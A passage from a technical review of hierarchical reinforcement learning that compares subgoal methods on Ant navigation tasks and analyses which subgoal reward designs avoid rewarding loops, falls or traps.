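| Task | S3 | HRAC | HIRO | HIRO in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Fall | 37% | 0% | 6% | 66% |
| Ant Push | 19% | 18% | 13% | 92% |
| Ant Maze | 83% | 83% | 79% | 99% |

S3 has a clear advantage only in Ant Fall. The reported errors imply that HRAC's 18% in Ant Push comes from one run that succeeded about 90% of the time and four that never succeeded. The 2018 figures are for the best policy found within 10 million steps, so they are not directly comparable, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the agents in the new comparison had not finished learning. S3 may help agents learn Ant Fall sooner, but the experiment does not show whether it improves their final performance.

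### What makes a subgoal reward safe

In much of the literature, "safe" means avoiding harm along the way. Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov (2026), in *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, limit the total cost, such as that of entering dangerous areas, that an agent may incur per episode. Their method builds on HRAC and uses the same straight-line reward for the low-level policy. One model predicts whether a subgoal lies in a safe area, and another simulates the low-level policy's next steps. Gorbov et al. found that these models were not enough, because the high-level policy could choose a subgoal in a safe area behind an obstacle, forcing the low-level policy into a long detour. They had to add an estimate of the cost of the rest of the episode. HRAC's adjacency penalty evidently did not rule out such subgoals.

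A reward can also be unsafe in the sense that it teaches the wrong behavior. Four conditions cover the failures described so far:

- The best behavior with the subgoal reward is also the best behavior for the task.
- Going round in a loop never earns more than stopping at the best point of the loop.
- Ending the episode by failing never earns more than carrying on.
- No place short of the subgoal earns more than the subgoal, or holds an agent that learns in small steps.

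The table applies them to the designs in this section, assuming that a fall ends the episode and that a planner's list follows the open route.

| Design | Best behavior unchanged | No profitable loop | No gain from failing | No trap short of the subgoal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minus straight-line distance (HIRO) | no | yes | no | no |
| The same with nearby subgoals (HRAC) | not guaranteed | yes | no | mostly |
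| Distance plus a graph bonus (G4RL) | no | no | no | not guaranteed |
| Potential-based shaping | yes | yes | only over whole episodes | yes |
| Plain progress | no | yes | not for the fall itself | yes |
| One value per subgoal (LG-AC) | no | yes | not for the fall itself | yes |

The straight-line designs fail the test on falling because they penalize every step short of the subgoal, and a fall ends the penalties. This has the same effect as the terminal bonus in potential-based shaping, but a designer may miss it more easily because no single step brings a large reward.

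Potential-based shaping comes closest to meeting all four conditions, yet it did worst in the comparison by Serris and colleagues. This is because the conditions only describe what a fully trained agent would prefer. Where a fall can end the episode, plain progress or LG-AC is the better choice on present evidence, as long as rushing does not earn a higher discounted total.

Keeping potential-based shaping and adding a penalty of 4 for falling cancels the largest reward that a fall can bring, but it also changes the task. Suppose the goal is 100 steps away, so that reaching it is worth 0.37 after discounting, and falls happen about halfway, where the penalty is worth 2.44. A robot that falls in more than about 13% of its attempts then gets a higher return by standing still than by trying to reach the goal, and almost every robot falls more often than that while learning to walk.
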